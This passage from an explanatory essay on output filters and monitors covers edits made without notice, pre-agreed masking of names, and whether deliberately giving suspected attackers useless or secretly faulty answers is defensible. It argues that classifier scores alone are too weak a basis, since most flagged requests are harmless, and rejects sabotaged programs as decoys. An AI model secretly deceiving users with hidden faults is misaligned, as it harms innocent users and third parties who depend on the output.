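Some edits don't need a notice, because they leave nobody relying on a wrong result. For example, a filter might block a command that would have corrupted a database, or mask a name in a comment that no program or agent uses. Logging these edits is enough, so there is a record if the person who judged them harmless was wrong.

People can also agree to a type of edit in advance. A hospital may set its filter to mask patients' names in every report sent to an outside contractor, and the contractor doesn't need a reminder each time. The agreement has to be specific, though. A contractor who knows that names will appear as numbered placeholders can write code that still works, but a notice that "we may modify content for safety" is too vague for that.

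The hardest case is deliberately deceiving an attacker. Security teams have long used decoys, such as fake passwords that raise an alarm when someone tries them, and these work only if the attacker doesn't recognize them. A company could defend secretly giving a useless answer on similar grounds if it had strong evidence that the particular account belonged to an attacker and a person had reviewed that evidence. A classifier's score alone isn't strong enough. In the earlier example of a monitor that caught 888 dangerous requests and wrongly flagged 4,995 harmless ones, about 85% of the deceptive answers would have gone to harmless requests.

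Even against a confirmed attacker, a working program with a hidden fault is a poor decoy. A fake password does nothing until somebody tries to use it, but the attacker may sell the program, publish it or install it on someone else's computer, and the people who then depend on it will not know about the fault.
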